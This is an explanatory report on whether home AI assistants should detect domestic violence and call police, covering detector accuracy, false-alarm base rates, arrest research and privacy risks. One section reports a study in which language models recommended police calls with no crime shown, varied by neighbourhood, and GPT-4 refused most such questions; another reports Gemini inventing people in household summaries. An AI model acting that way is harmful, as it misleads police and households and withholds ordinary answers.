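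American subscribers to Google Home Premium, a paid plan, can also use a feature called Emergency calling in the phone app. A person taps a button beside a camera clip or a sound alert, and the phone connects to the 911 centre nearest the home, even if the caller is in another city. A relative who sees an attack on a camera could therefore get help to the right address. The 911 centre sees the caller's own number and, according to Google's *Troubleshoot emergency calling*, can ring back on that phone if the line drops, so the return call doesn't sound on the speaker in the house.

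Google also lets subscribers with an American address set their speakers to listen for smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass. The speaker saves a clip and sends an alert to the app. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* says this function "can't contact emergency services", so a person still has to decide to call.

Apple's HomePod comes closest to what people imagine a smart speaker does, because anyone can tell it to "Call 911" or "Call emergency services". According to Apple's *Use HomePod for phone calls*, the HomePod places the call through the iPhone the household has linked to it for personal requests, and the caller talks and listens through the HomePod. If that iPhone is unavailable, the HomePod tries to start the call over Bluetooth on any nearby iPhone that detected the same request, and the caller then uses that iPhone's microphone and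 speaker.

Apple's instructions don't limit calls to the police by country, but a HomePod needs a linked iPhone to make them. That phone may belong to the abuser. The victim's call would then go through his phone, and he could easily notice and end it if he were holding the phone.

### Recordings obtained after a crime

News reports about Tijeras often mentioned an Arkansas murder case as an earlier example of a speaker "involved" in a crime. The speaker's role there was quite different, since police investigating a death in November 2015 wanted recordings from an Echo as possible evidence. According to Fox News, Amazon at first refused to comply with the warrants but eventually released the recordings. Hassan reported that the suspect handed them over in 2017, after prosecutors said the device contained evidence. Both accounts can be true if Amazon released the recordings once the suspect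 had agreed.

In Arkansas, the speaker did not alert anyone. The police sought data from the company and received it more than a year later. Such recordings may help a court decide what happened, but they do not bring help during an attack. The recording Kelly heard at court was of a different kind. It was of her emergency call and included the operator's voice.

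## Can a device tell abuse from an ordinary argument?

Software can recognise some sounds of violence, such as a gunshot or breaking glass, and it can usually tell a violent film clip from a harmless one. Deciding that one resident is abusing another is much harder, because an ordinary argument may be louder than abuse, and a lot of abuse happens in a normal voice or without speech.

### What a device could try to detect

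Philosophers who have examined the idea of a smart speaker that reports violence list several things it could look for, roughly from easy to hard to detect.

A call for help is the easiest sign to detect, because the device only has to recognise a few words it already knows. Even this gets harder when people don't speak clearly. Mitsis, Hadjikyriakos and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features*, trained a small model to spot 49 common words. It missed 1.4 percent of them in audiobook recordings. In acted dialogue, it missed 24 percent when the actors followed a script and 51 percent when they improvised. The model had to run on a very small chip. A home assistant can use a larger one, but a frightened person shouting from another room is also harder to understand than an actor.

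An assault may produce screams or the sound of blows, breaking glass or falling furniture, but children also scream when they play, and people drop pans. Some very dangerous assaults, such as strangulation, make little noise because the victim can't call out.

Software can transcribe speech and a language model can label the threats in it, but somebody has to define a threat first. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, had a model label lines of speech from films and web videos. Their first definition included giving orders, and the model marked 715 lines as threats, many of them ordinary commands. When they limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129. The narrower definition makes sense for finding assaults, but it leaves out orders about what to wear or whom to see, which can be part of coercive control.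 Both definitions could miss a sentence like "remember what happened last time", which sounds like a threat only to someone who knows what happened.

Emotional abuse, such as insults and humiliation, can be quiet. Software can estimate emotion from a voice, but anger is a poor guide to abuse. Both people in an ordinary argument may be angry, and an abuser may stay calm while the victim shouts. Mitsis and colleagues set out to detect domestic violence in conversation, but they could not find enough suitable recordings, so they switched to detecting emotions in scenes performed by ten actors. Only 44 percent of the clips that their final model labelled angry were correctly labelled, and it found 37.5 percent of the angry clips.

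A single recording may contain no sign of coercive control, which can extend over months or years. Suppose a man asks his wife where she has been, and she tells him. She may be making small talk or afraid of giving the wrong answer, and the recording could sound the same either way. A device would need a long history of the household to tell the difference, and it would still miss what happened by text message or at the bank. That history would also be useful to an abuser who controls the account.

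Device logs could show repeated behaviour, but each entry would look like ordinary use. *Artificial intelligence in intimate partner violence risk pathways* (Bailo, Nittari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 125 studies and classified only four as dealing with coercive control. It warns that no single dataset can safely represent coercive control.

Of the things a device might try to detect, the risk of future violence is the most speculative. Much of the research on it uses police, court and medical records. Bailo and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support predicting individual killings of women. They also warn that a low risk score should not reassure anyone, because it means only that the model raised no alert on the data it had. In December 2024, de Boer, Mackelprang and colleagues wrote in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Risk of Family Violence* that no review had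 yet combined the evidence on how accurately AI identifies people at risk of committing family violence.

### How a sound detector works

A sound detector first cuts the recording into short clips, often two to ten seconds long. It then turns each clip into numbers that describe how much energy the sound has at different pitches. These numbers are commonly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which are based on a pitch scale that follows human hearing.

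These numbers go into a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which patterns belong to which kind of sound. The classifier gives the clip a score for each kind of sound. If the score for "scream" passes a threshold the designers chose, the system sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more screams but causes more false alarms.

Engineers have been building such systems for the home for years. One from 2018 recorded continuously and sent the sound to a server, which sorted it into gunshots, explosions, breaking glass, screams and sirens. It was meant to notify the emergency services, and its best classifier was 89 percent accurate. Muraleedharan and Garcia-Constantino (2022), in *Domestic Violence Detection Using Smart Microphones*, ran their classifier inside the home on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The system e-mailed relatives, friends or volunteers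 when it detected violence. Their two models were 83 and 71 percent accurate.

Those percentages describe how well the systems sorted test clips. Muraleedharan and Garcia-Constantino used AudioSet, Google's collection of labelled sounds, and a set of recordings in which actors speak with different emotions. A system trained this way can learn to recognise a scream or an angry voice, but it has no examples from which to learn the difference between an abusive relationship and an unhappy one. A single accuracy figure also combines missed cases with false alarms, which have very different consequences in a home.

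Better training data would be hard to collect because people would have to let researchers record their private lives, and an abuser is unlikely to agree. *The Sounds of Home* (2024) describes recordings made over seven days in the homes of eight people aged 55 to 80. The researchers removed the speech automatically. Such recordings can help a classifier learn ordinary household noise, but any threats would have been removed with the rest of the speech.

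### How recent detectors perform

Detectors do best with short sounds that are easy to tell apart. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and CRNN Models* (Ellafi, Matraw and Alshegwee, 2025) reports 98 percent accuracy for emergency sounds of this kind in the home.

Abuse is harder to detect in conversation. In a thesis at Nottingham Trent University, Anwar (2023) combined people's words with the sound of their voices to identify violent conversations, and reached an F1 score of 0.85. F1 scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the system finds most of the real cases and that most of its alarms are correct.

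Mokhtari and colleagues report a much higher score for video with sound. They had a model analyse the picture and soundtrack of 799 clips together and decide whether a security operator needed to look at each one. Its F1 score was 0.968. A speaker without a camera would have only the sound. One of the study's two human annotators used the picture in every clip he or she thought needed attention, and sound or speech in 86 percent of them.

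We can't learn much about abuse at home from the high score. Most of the clips came from films, web videos and news, and 499 of the 799 were violent. Only eight had abuse as their first label.

The researchers also ran a separate sound classifier over the moments in which the annotators had relied on sound. It detected a violence-related sound in 76 percent of the shootings, 52 percent of the explosions, 25 percent of the fights and 11 percent of the abuse. When the researchers lowered the threshold, the figures rose to 83 percent for fights and 39 percent for abuse, but the classifier also detected a violence-related sound in 41 percent of the violent moments for which the annotators had not used sound. It labelled fights "explosion" more often than anything else.

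There were only 18 such moments of abuse, so 11 percent is two of them. The researchers' explanation is that the classifier's categories hardly cover the sound of blows and cries, which is convincing despite the small sample.

Their results also give a rough false alarm rate. On a smaller set of 151 clips, they tested a version in which a language model read a written description of everything that other software had detected. The published rates imply that it found 88 of the 92 violent clips and wrongly flagged about six of the 59 normal ones, or one in ten. Normal film scenes may be more dramatic than an evening at home, so the false alarm rate in a home could be lower.

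Researchers sometimes remove difficult sound before a test. *AViS-Mamba* (2026), which describes another detector that combines sound and picture, excluded clips that were silent or had mostly dubbed, narrated or off-scene sound. It did this to compare methods fairly, and it also tested one full set without the filter. A device in a living room would often pick up off-scene sound from the television.

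In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) tested their system on everyday sound. Sixteen volunteers recorded about 250 hours of their daily lives, which allowed the researchers to count false alarms. These recordings make the study useful, even though its phones date from 2011 and 2013 and newer methods should do better.

Their first classifier looked for screams and crying in two-second samples and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the samples that contained neither. A second classifier, trained on the sounds of household machines, traffic, television and crowds, reduced this to about 1 percent, or about 15 minutes of false alarms in 24 hours. The system then held back repeated alarms, which left about one false alarm every three hours. One volunteer had nearly 1,200 false alarms in 13.5 hours, largely because of music and television, and holding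 back repeats cut these to 11.

The volunteers' recordings contained no real screams, so the researchers measured detection using screams and crying from films, television, the internet and student actors, mixed with other sounds. With false alarms at about 1 percent, the system detected more than 95 percent of the clean samples but only 51 percent of those with the loudest background. It could not tell a happy scream from a frightened one, or a scream on television from one in the room.

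### When a language model decides whether to call the police

A language model can analyze a whole scene and recommend a response. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested this with 928 Ring camera videos that the cameras' owners had shared publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators recorded what the person was doing. About 39 percent of the videos showed an actual or attempted theft or break-in.

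The researchers gave three models up to ten still frames from each video, without sound. They asked in one prompt whether a crime was happening and in another whether the police should be called, and repeated each prompt three times.

| Share of answers that were "yes" | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Call the police, all videos | 20% | 46% | 44% |
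| Call the police, videos without a crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times in five, and its percentages leave out the refusals.

The models seldom said that a crime was happening, yet they often recommended calling the police. These answers can be consistent, since a person might reasonably call about someone who seems to be preparing a break-in. But a recommendation is useful only if it depends on what is happening. In neighbourhoods where fewer than half of the residents were white, Claude recommended calling the police for about 45 percent of the videos that showed a crime and about the same share of those that didn't. GPT-4 and Claude also gave different types of answer to the police question for 77 percent of the videos.

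The answers varied by neighbourhood, although the researchers had not told the models where the videos came from. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police 65 percent of the time in mostly white neighbourhoods and 52 percent of the time in the others. But after the researchers accounted for the activity, the time of day, the person's appearance and other features of the neighbourhood, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more of the residents were white.

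These two results differ in direction for Gemini. For videos without a crime, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the neighbourhoods in any of the models. At night, all three models were more likely to recommend calling the police. The study gives good evidence that the answers depended on something other than the person's actions, but it doesn't show a simple bias against one kind of neighbourhood.

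The videos showed people outside a home, whom the prompts called "unfamiliar", whereas an assistant looking for abuse would be judging people who live together. The models are also more than two years old, so their error rates should not be applied to current ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reuses a GPT-4 answer from the study as an example, which is not a new test. A company that wanted an assistant to report abuse could test its own model the same way, using scenes of abuse and of ordinary arguments.

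### Gemini in a family home

For the Verge article *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*, Tuohy filled her house with cameras and had Gemini for Home describe 72 hours of family life. When her husband left the house with a shotgun, the alert described it as a garden tool. When Tuohy brandished a large knife at a camera, the descriptions used words like "chopping" or "carving" but didn't mention a knife. She asked Google whether the software avoided naming weapons on purpose. Either way, an assistant that relied on these descriptions could miss an armed threat.

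Most of the individual alerts were accurate. The evening summaries were about 80 percent correct, and some added people who weren't there. In one, Tuohy's daughter was greeting trick-or-treaters on Halloween, when she was actually out. In another, Tuohy and her husband were relaxing on the couch with other people, though only the two of them were home. In a report of violence, such a mistake could give the police a witness or suspect who had not been in the house.

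The version Tuohy tested analysed only video. Google now includes screaming and gunshots among the sounds its descriptions can mention, so a new test might go better. A weekend in one house also cannot show how often the software makes these mistakes.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. The base rate is the share of all examined cases in which that thing is present.

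Suppose devices listen in on 1,000,000 household evenings, and an assault takes place on 1,000 of them. The detector catches 90 percent of the assaults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 999,000 evenings. It therefore catches 900 assaults and misses 100, but it also raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct.

The general formula, where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of assaults detected and *f* is the share of other evenings with a false alarm, is:

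share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The next table uses the same invented million evenings and keeps detection at 90 percent.

| Evenings with an assault | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

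If every alarm went straight to the police, about eleven out of twelve visits in the first row would be mistakes, and a mistaken visit can do harm.

A false alarm rate of 1 percent per evening would also be hard to achieve. Researchers often report errors per clip, and a four-hour evening contains 7,200 two-second clips. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would make 72 errors an evening. Sharma and colleagues' system raised a false alarm about every three hours, even after holding back repeated alarms. At that rate, a million four-hour evenings would produce more than 1.3 million false alarms. The system would need to improve more than a hundredfold to match the first row of the table.

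Some homes would probably have more false alarms than others. A home with a loud television or a baby that cries a lot could have them night after night, as the volunteer with the music and television did.

### What would make alarms more reliable

The designers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the device would then miss more screams. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, with little background sound, a stricter setting reduced false alarms from 1.38 percent of samples to 0.06 percent, while detection fell from 96 to 83 percent. Detection fell much further with a loud background, from 80 to 51 percent, when false alarms were cut from 5.7 to 1.3 percent. A threshold that works well in a quiet room might therefore miss many screams in a noisy one.

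The base rate would be higher if the detector ran only in homes with a known history of violence, or where a victim had asked for it. In the table, making assaults ten times as common raises the share of alarms that are real about as much as cutting false alarms to a tenth. But a victim could safely ask for the detector only if the abuser did not control the device.

The system could also wait for several signs, such as a scream, a thud and a threatening sentence. This works best when the signs rarely occur together without abuse, but a crime drama on television can produce all three within a few seconds.

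A person could also check each alarm. Suppose reviewers in the first example reject nine out of ten false alarms and pass on every real one. The police would then receive 900 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about 47 percent would be real.

Somebody would first have to review all 10,890 alarms. The two annotators in Mokhtari and colleagues' study took a median of 2.6 and 1.8 minutes per clip, though they also had to mark the incidents and give their evidence. At two minutes per alarm, the reviews would take 363 hours per million evenings, which a large company could easily afford. If there were a false alarm every three hours, the reviews would take more than 44,000 hours for the same number of evenings.

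For the victim, the delay matters more than the cost. Sharma and colleagues suggested that friends could check the alarms, and they estimated the wait from ordinary Facebook posts, where the median time to a first comment was about 15 minutes in the two smallest groups. Friends might respond faster to an emergency alert, but they might also be asleep. When Emma-Louise Kelly called for help through Siri, the police took about 20 minutes to arrive, and a 15-minute check would have nearly doubled her wait. The researchers also mention a spouse as a possible recipient of the alerts, which would be dangerous if the spouse were the attacker.

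A staffed centre could respond faster, but strangers would listen to recordings from people's homes, most of which would be false alarms. Human reviewers should be good at recognising a television or a child at play. They would have more trouble when the sound is real but its meaning is unclear. Mokhtari and colleagues' annotators agreed on 29 of the 30 clips they both judged, but most were clear-cut. On one clip that showed only threatening stares, both answered "Unsure".

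## What happens to a household after the police are called?

A correct alarm is useful only if the victim is better off after the police come. Researchers have tested this since the early 1980s, mostly by checking whether the violence happens again. Their evidence comes from calls made by people, often someone other than the victim. *Deterrence or Backlash?* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands, an English county of 3 million people. Neighbours and other third parties made 67 percent of the calls. An automatic report would resemble these third-party calls because the victim doesn't decide to make it.

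### Does reporting reduce later violence?

Police records leave out assaults that nobody reported, so they can't show how often violence recurs after the police are called. *Police Intervention and the Repeat of Domestic Assault* (Felson, Ackerman and Gallagher, 2005) instead used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which interviews Americans up to six times over three years. It followed 2,564 people who had been assaulted by a current or former partner. About 17 percent of them were assaulted again by the same partner during the survey.

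Repeat assaults were less common when the police knew about the first one, even after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the first assault, the partner's earlier violence and the couple's social background. An arrest made little further difference. In data from the same survey for 1996 to 2012, the risk of repeat violence was 34 percent lower after a report to the police and 40 percent lower among people who used victim services.

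Felson and colleagues also tested whether abusers retaliate against victims who call the police. They found no sign that repeat assaults were more common after a victim's own call than after a neighbour's, and no sign of retaliation when the victim had signed a complaint. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a police visit will provoke an abuser, but the victims who most expected retaliation may never have called.

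In an older survey, 15 percent of the women who called the police were assaulted again within about six months, compared with 41 percent of those who did not call. Some of that gap may be because women at lower risk were more willing to call. Statistical adjustments can reduce this bias but not remove it completely.

Cities also differ in how much help is available. In *Intimate Partner Violence in U.S. Metropolitan Areas*, Xie, Lauritsen and Heimer found less partner violence in places with more police officers per resident, and also in places with more social service workers.

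### The arrest experiments

Officers who attend can advise the couple, send one of them away or make an arrest. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes a trial in 1981 and 1982 in which police chose among these responses at random. Each officer carried a pad of coloured forms in random order, and the colour of the top form determined what the officer should do. The trial covered 314 minor assaults in which both people were still there when the police came, and excluded cases with severe injuries. The researchers then checked police records for six months and tried to interview the victims every two weeks.

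| What the police did | Suspects violent again, police records | Suspects violent again, victims' interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested the suspect | 10% | 19% |
| Gave advice | 19% | 37% |
| Sent the suspect away for eight hours | 24% | 33% |

Arrest did best on both measures, although some of the differences could be chance. Only about half of the victims completed all the interviews. Officers also arrested a fifth of the men they were supposed to advise or send away, and the men they arrested were probably the more difficult ones.

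The victims' accounts suggest that the officers' manner also mattered. After an arrest, about 9 percent of suspects were violent again if the victim felt the police had listened to her, compared with about 26 percent if she felt they had not. Officers responding to an automatic report might find it harder to show a victim that they are listening if she hadn't wanted them to come.

Five more cities ran similar experiments, and their published results conflicted. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan pooled 4,032 of these cases and measured them all the same way in a 2001 brief for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. From interviews with victims, they estimated that 36 percent of the men assigned to arrest offended again, compared with 48 percent of the others. Police records showed a reduction of only 4 to 10 percent, which could be due to chance. Most of the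 men did not offend against the same victim again, whatever the police did. About 8 percent of the interviewed victims suffered more than 82 percent of the new incidents.

All these experiments began after the police had arrived, so they compare an arrest with a warning and can't show whether a victim would have been better off with no visit.

The West Midlands study is much larger and more recent. Some officers arrest more readily than others, and among calls with a similar time, area and urgency, it is close to random which patrol is free to respond. Amaral and colleagues used this chance variation to compare similar calls handled by stricter and more lenient officers. They estimate that an arrest cut the chance of another domestic violence call from the same place within a year by 51 percent. A simple comparison of cases with and without an arrest showed no effect, probably because the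 police tend to arrest in the more dangerous cases.

There is good evidence that the violence itself fell, and not only the number of calls. The researchers found that later calls were less serious and that fewer of them came from third parties. If frightened victims had stopped calling, we would expect the opposite.

The days after a police visit can be dangerous. Researchers estimated that, without an arrest, 23 percent of victims suffered more abuse within 48 hours, and that an arrest prevented almost all of it. These estimates apply to borderline cases, in which one officer would make an arrest and another would not. They may not hold in places where the police already arrest most suspects.

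### Deaths among the Milwaukee victims

One of the five later experiments took place in Milwaukee in 1987 and 1988. It compared an arrest, usually followed by release within hours, with a warning that left the couple together at home. Twenty-three years later, Sherman and Harris searched death records for all 1,125 victims (*Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, 2014). They found that 70 of the 754 victims in the arrest group had died (9.3 percent), compared with 21 of the 371 in the warning group (5.7 percent).

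Victims' death rate was 64 percent higher after an arrest than after a warning, though the margin of error runs from 2 to 163 percent. It was 98 percent higher among Black victims and 9 percent higher among white victims. The gap was widest among Black victims who had jobs, with 14 deaths among the 125 in the arrest group and none among the 67 in the warning group.

Murder accounted for only three of the 91 deaths, and the murder rate was the same in both groups. Most of the difference came from heart disease and other illnesses. Sherman and Harris suggest that seeing a partner arrested caused lasting stress, which damaged the victims' health. Nobody had interviewed the victims after the first six months, so this remains a guess.

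The result deserves attention because the officers followed the lottery in 98 percent of cases, which is rare in research on policing. But Sherman and Harris had not predicted it, and they tested 22 subgroups, so some of the striking differences could be due to chance. The two groups also differed at the start in how many suspects had jobs and how many people had been arrested before. Adjusting for these differences raised the estimated effect to 85 percent, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

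*Estimating the negative and racialized consequences of the police-centric response* (Kajeepeta, 2022) looked for a similar effect across the United States by comparing state arrest laws with deaths from all causes among women aged 20 to 54 between 1980 and 2019. Laws that require an arrest had no detectable effect, while laws that only recommend one appeared to increase deaths. If arrests were shortening victims' lives, we would expect the stricter laws to do more harm. However, the figures cover all women, so a real effect on the minority who had been abused could be too small to show up in the total.

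The police attended both groups in Milwaukee, so the deaths are evidence about the effect of arrest and only weak evidence about the effect of calling the police. But the person or device that calls can't choose what the officers do when they arrive.

### Laws that require an arrest

In much of the United States, officers have little choice either. According to *Laws Enacted Will Stay Enacted* (2026), 29 states and the District of Columbia have mandatory arrest laws. Sixteen of these jurisdictions require at least one arrest whenever officers have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that abuse occurred. The Minneapolis result helped persuade legislators to pass such laws, although Sherman and Berk had warned that it was too early to require an arrest in every case.

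*Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?* (Iyengar, 2007) is the best-known criticism of mandatory arrest laws. Iyengar used FBI homicide data for 1976 to 2003 to study states before and after they passed such a law, using states without one as a comparison. Killings of partners rose by about 60 percent in the states with mandatory arrest. She argued that victims stop calling the police when they know a call will lead to an arrest, so the police lose the chance to interrupt the violence. She also found that killings of other family members fell. Child abuse is usually reported by teachers, doctors or other third parties, and the prospect of an arrest is less likely to deter them.

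Chin and Cunningham (2019), in *Revisiting the effect of warrantless domestic violence arrest laws*, updated the list of state laws and, contrary to earlier research, found no evidence that mandatory arrest raised partner homicides. They found some evidence that laws letting officers decide whether to arrest reduced killings of current and former spouses.

Zeoli, Norris and Brenner (2011) pointed out in *Mandatory, Preferred, or Discretionary* that findings depend heavily on which laws a researcher counts as mandatory. Iyengar listed 14 states and the District of Columbia, about half the number in the 2026 article. Kajeepeta reviewed the American research and concluded that most of it found no link between mandatory arrest and the overall level of partner violence. The 60 percent figure is therefore poor evidence against calling the police.

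An abuser may still retaliate sometimes. In *Exposure Reduction or Retaliation?*, Dugan, Nagin and Rosenfeld compared services and policies against domestic violence in 48 large American cities between 1976 and 1996. Several were associated with fewer partner homicides, but others with more, perhaps because they angered an abuser without getting the victim away from him.

Iyengar's idea about victims' behaviour is also plausible, even if her homicide figure is wrong. A woman who does not want her partner arrested can decide not to call the police. If a smart speaker might call them for her, she could unplug it or try to keep quiet during an attack.

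### What victims say about calling the police

Victims can feel less safe after calling the police, even though violence falls on average. *Who Will Help Me?*, a 2015 survey by the American National Domestic Violence Hotline, covered 637 women who had contacted the hotline. Of those who had ever called the police, about a fifth felt safer afterwards and about a third felt less safe. Roughly a quarter said that the police had arrested them or threatened to. In the hotline's second survey, in 2021, people who felt less safe after calling the police again outnumbered those who felt safer.

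The hotline surveyed people who were still looking for help and who chose to answer. A woman whose partner stopped abusing her after one police visit has less reason to contact a helpline, so the surveys probably over-represent bad experiences. They can't show what share of all callers regret calling, but they do show that many victims have reasons to avoid the police besides fear of the abuser.

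### Other consequences for the victim

The police sometimes arrest the victim. Kajeepeta found that researchers had studied this more than any other harm of policing partner violence. The evidence she reviewed suggests that pro-arrest policies have made it more common. Officers usually arrive after the violence has stopped and find two people who disagree about what happened. A victim who fought back may have left a visible scratch on her abuser, while bruises from an attempt to strangle her may not have appeared yet. In Australia, the police have made this mistake more often with First Nations women, women from migrant backgrounds and women with disabilities.

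A recording might help the officers, but it could also mislead them. If an assistant reports a woman's raised voice and a crash, the police may arrive already suspecting her.

A police visit can also lead to a child protection inquiry, because officers often pass on reports about homes with children. Some victims say they avoid the police for fear of losing their children. Kajeepeta tested for a wider effect in 160 large American counties. Overall, counties where the police made arrests in a larger share of partner violence cases did not have more reports of child maltreatment. In counties with few Black residents, however, higher arrest rates were associated with more reports about Black children. County averages can't show what happened to a particular family, so these findings don't contradict victims' accounts.

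Victims who rent can lose their homes. Some American towns have nuisance rules that penalise landlords when the police are called to a property too often. Norristown, Pennsylvania, could act against a landlord after three calls about "disorderly behavior" in four months. In 2012 Lakisha Briggs, who had already received warnings under this rule, begged a neighbour not to call the police after her former boyfriend attacked her. Somebody called anyway, and a helicopter took her to hospital with a stab wound to the neck. The town then pressed her landlord to evict her. She sued, and the town repealed the rule and settled the case. A 2022 federal law protects tenants who seek emergency help in places that receive certain housing grants. Where such rules remain, an assistant that raised false alarms as often as some detectors do could push a household to a three-call limit within a day.

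Immigrants also risk deportation, because the United States can deport a non-citizen convicted of a domestic violence offence. A victim may fear the deportation of a partner whose income or visa she depends on, or her own if the police arrest the wrong person. Contact with the police can also help her stay, because victims who assist an investigation can apply for a U visa. But the government grants victims only 10,000 of these a year, and applicants wait for years.

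Black and Indigenous families have more reason than other families to fear police violence or an inquiry that takes their children away. But they suffer partner violence too and may need urgent help, so an assistant that ignored an attack in their homes would also be treating them unfairly.

### When the alarm is wrong

If an assistant mistakes a film for an assault and contacts the police, the harm could begin when the dispatcher decides how urgent the report is. In the West Midlands, call handlers give 60 percent of domestic violence calls the highest priority, and the police aim to reach those addresses within 15 minutes. A human caller can tell the dispatcher who is in the house, whether anyone has a weapon and whether the noise has stopped. An assistant might be unable to provide this information, and the dispatcher would probably then assume the worst.

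The residents could not easily send the officers away. A couple who were only watching television would say that nothing had happened, but a frightened victim with her abuser beside her might say the same. Officers therefore have good reason to question people separately and ask to look around.

The police can sometimes enter a home without permission. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled that they may enter without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody inside is seriously injured or about to be. In that case, officers had looked through a window and seen someone throw a punch. An alert from a smart speaker would be weaker evidence by itself, though officers could have stronger grounds to enter if they also heard shouting inside.

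Officers who are lawfully inside a home can look for an injured person and can generally seize evidence of another crime if it is in plain view, so a false alarm about violence could end in a drugs charge. If the residents had been arguing and one of them had a scratch, a mandatory arrest law might also lead the officers to arrest someone even though there had been no abuse.

In rare cases, a false report gets somebody killed. In December 2017 a hoax caller told the police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. Officers surrounded the address he gave. Andrew Finch, who lived there and knew nothing about the call, came to the door unarmed, and an officer shot him dead. A typical alert from an assistant would be less extreme than the caller's story, but officers who expect violence may misread an ordinary movement, whether the false report came from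 a person or a machine.

Most mistaken visits would probably end with a conversation at the door, but the police may still keep a record. Amaral and colleagues could trace repeat incidents in the West Midlands because the police log the location of each call to within ten metres, whether or not anyone is charged. After a second false alarm, the household might look like one with a history of violence. Officers could instead take the next alert less seriously, which would be dangerous if that alert were real.

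### The father whom Google reported

A mistaken report can do lasting harm even if the police never come to the house. In August 2022 the New York Times reported the case of a San Francisco father it called Mark, whose young son had a painful swelling in the groin in February 2021. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to examine before a video appointment. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account.

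Google's software flagged the images as possible sexual abuse of a child. Two days after Mark took them, the company disabled his account. It also reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and this led to a police investigation. Mark lost his e-mail, his contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider.

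The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for Mark's searches, location history, messages, photographs and other files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark, because his phone number and e-mail address no longer worked. Mark learned about the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company still refused to restore his account.

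American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but it doesn't require them to report the sound of a quarrel. A photograph is also easier to check than a few seconds of shouting, because a reviewer, a doctor and a detective can all examine the same image later. In this case, a medical appointment explained why the photograph existed. The only explanation for shouting might be what the couple say about it, and one of them might be afraid to speak freely.

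The police also had months to investigate Mark, and they did so without going to his home. After a report of violence in progress, they would have to act within minutes, before anyone could check whether the software was right.

Losing an account, as Mark did, could cause further problems in a home whose devices depend on it. If a company suspended the account after reporting violence, the household could lose remote control of its locks, cameras and heating. The person who lost access might be the victim, and the company would not have to restore it just because the police cleared her.

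## What happens if the assistant tells the account holder?

Even if an assistant never contacts the police, it can put a victim in danger by telling the account holder what it has noticed. Home assistants normally do this, and it usually helps, for example when a smoke alarm sounds or a stranger tries the back door. But in a home with an abuser, the account holder may be the source of the danger. A message can put the victim at risk even if it doesn't mention violence, for example by telling an abusive man that his wife asked for a divorce lawyer's number.

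### How a finding reaches the account holder

The most immediate risk is that someone in the room overhears the reply, because a speaker answers a request for a helpline aloud. According to Google, anyone in the home can also ask for information the owner has made available to a speaker, unless the speaker has learned to recognise the owner's voice. Even then, it can mistake one person for another. If the victim owns the speaker, it could therefore read her calendar to her partner, including an appointment with a lawyer.

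Phone alerts reach people who are away from home. Google may send a camera notification that reads only "Person seen" and later update it with a fuller description. A man at work could learn that somebody is in the hall and, soon afterwards, that his wife is carrying a suitcase to the door. If he misses the alerts, he may read about it in the evening summary.

An account holder who already suspects something can search the camera history for anyone whose face the system can recognize. The results include every recorded event in which it detected that face, even if other people were there. A search for his wife could therefore show him who visited her. In May 2026 Android Authority reported that Gemini could also use saved household details, such as a nanny's name, to answer questions about the camera history.

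The account holder could also find out through voice history, which is slower but lasts longer. When a Google speaker doesn't recognise a voice, the company may store that person's requests in the device owner's account, where the owner can read them. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* gives the default storage period as 18 months. Residents can set up Voice Match, which recognises their voices and saves their requests to their own accounts. This would help a victim if the speaker recognised her, but it might not recognise her if she was whispering or crying. She could also turn on Guest Mode, which makes Google delete requests from the owner's account automatically. But she would have to say the command aloud, and anyone else in the home can turn the mode off.

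SafeLives, a British domestic abuse charity, warned about voice history in July 2019, after the government announced that Alexa would answer health questions with information from the National Health Service (NHS) website. Bakheit (2019), an analyst at the charity, pointed out that an abuser could easily download the transcripts. She gave the examples of questions about pregnancy and birth control, and noted that a third of domestic abuse begins in pregnancy. Amazon had said that customers controlled their own voice history and could review or delete it. But in a shared home, the customer who controls the history may be the person the victim is hiding the question from.

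Bakheit described a risk and asked for more research, but she didn't report a case of an abuser finding such a question. She drew on an earlier project that gathered the views of more than 200 survivors and 350 people who supported them. Many of the women had removed all technology from their lives, often on professional advice, and this left them more isolated.

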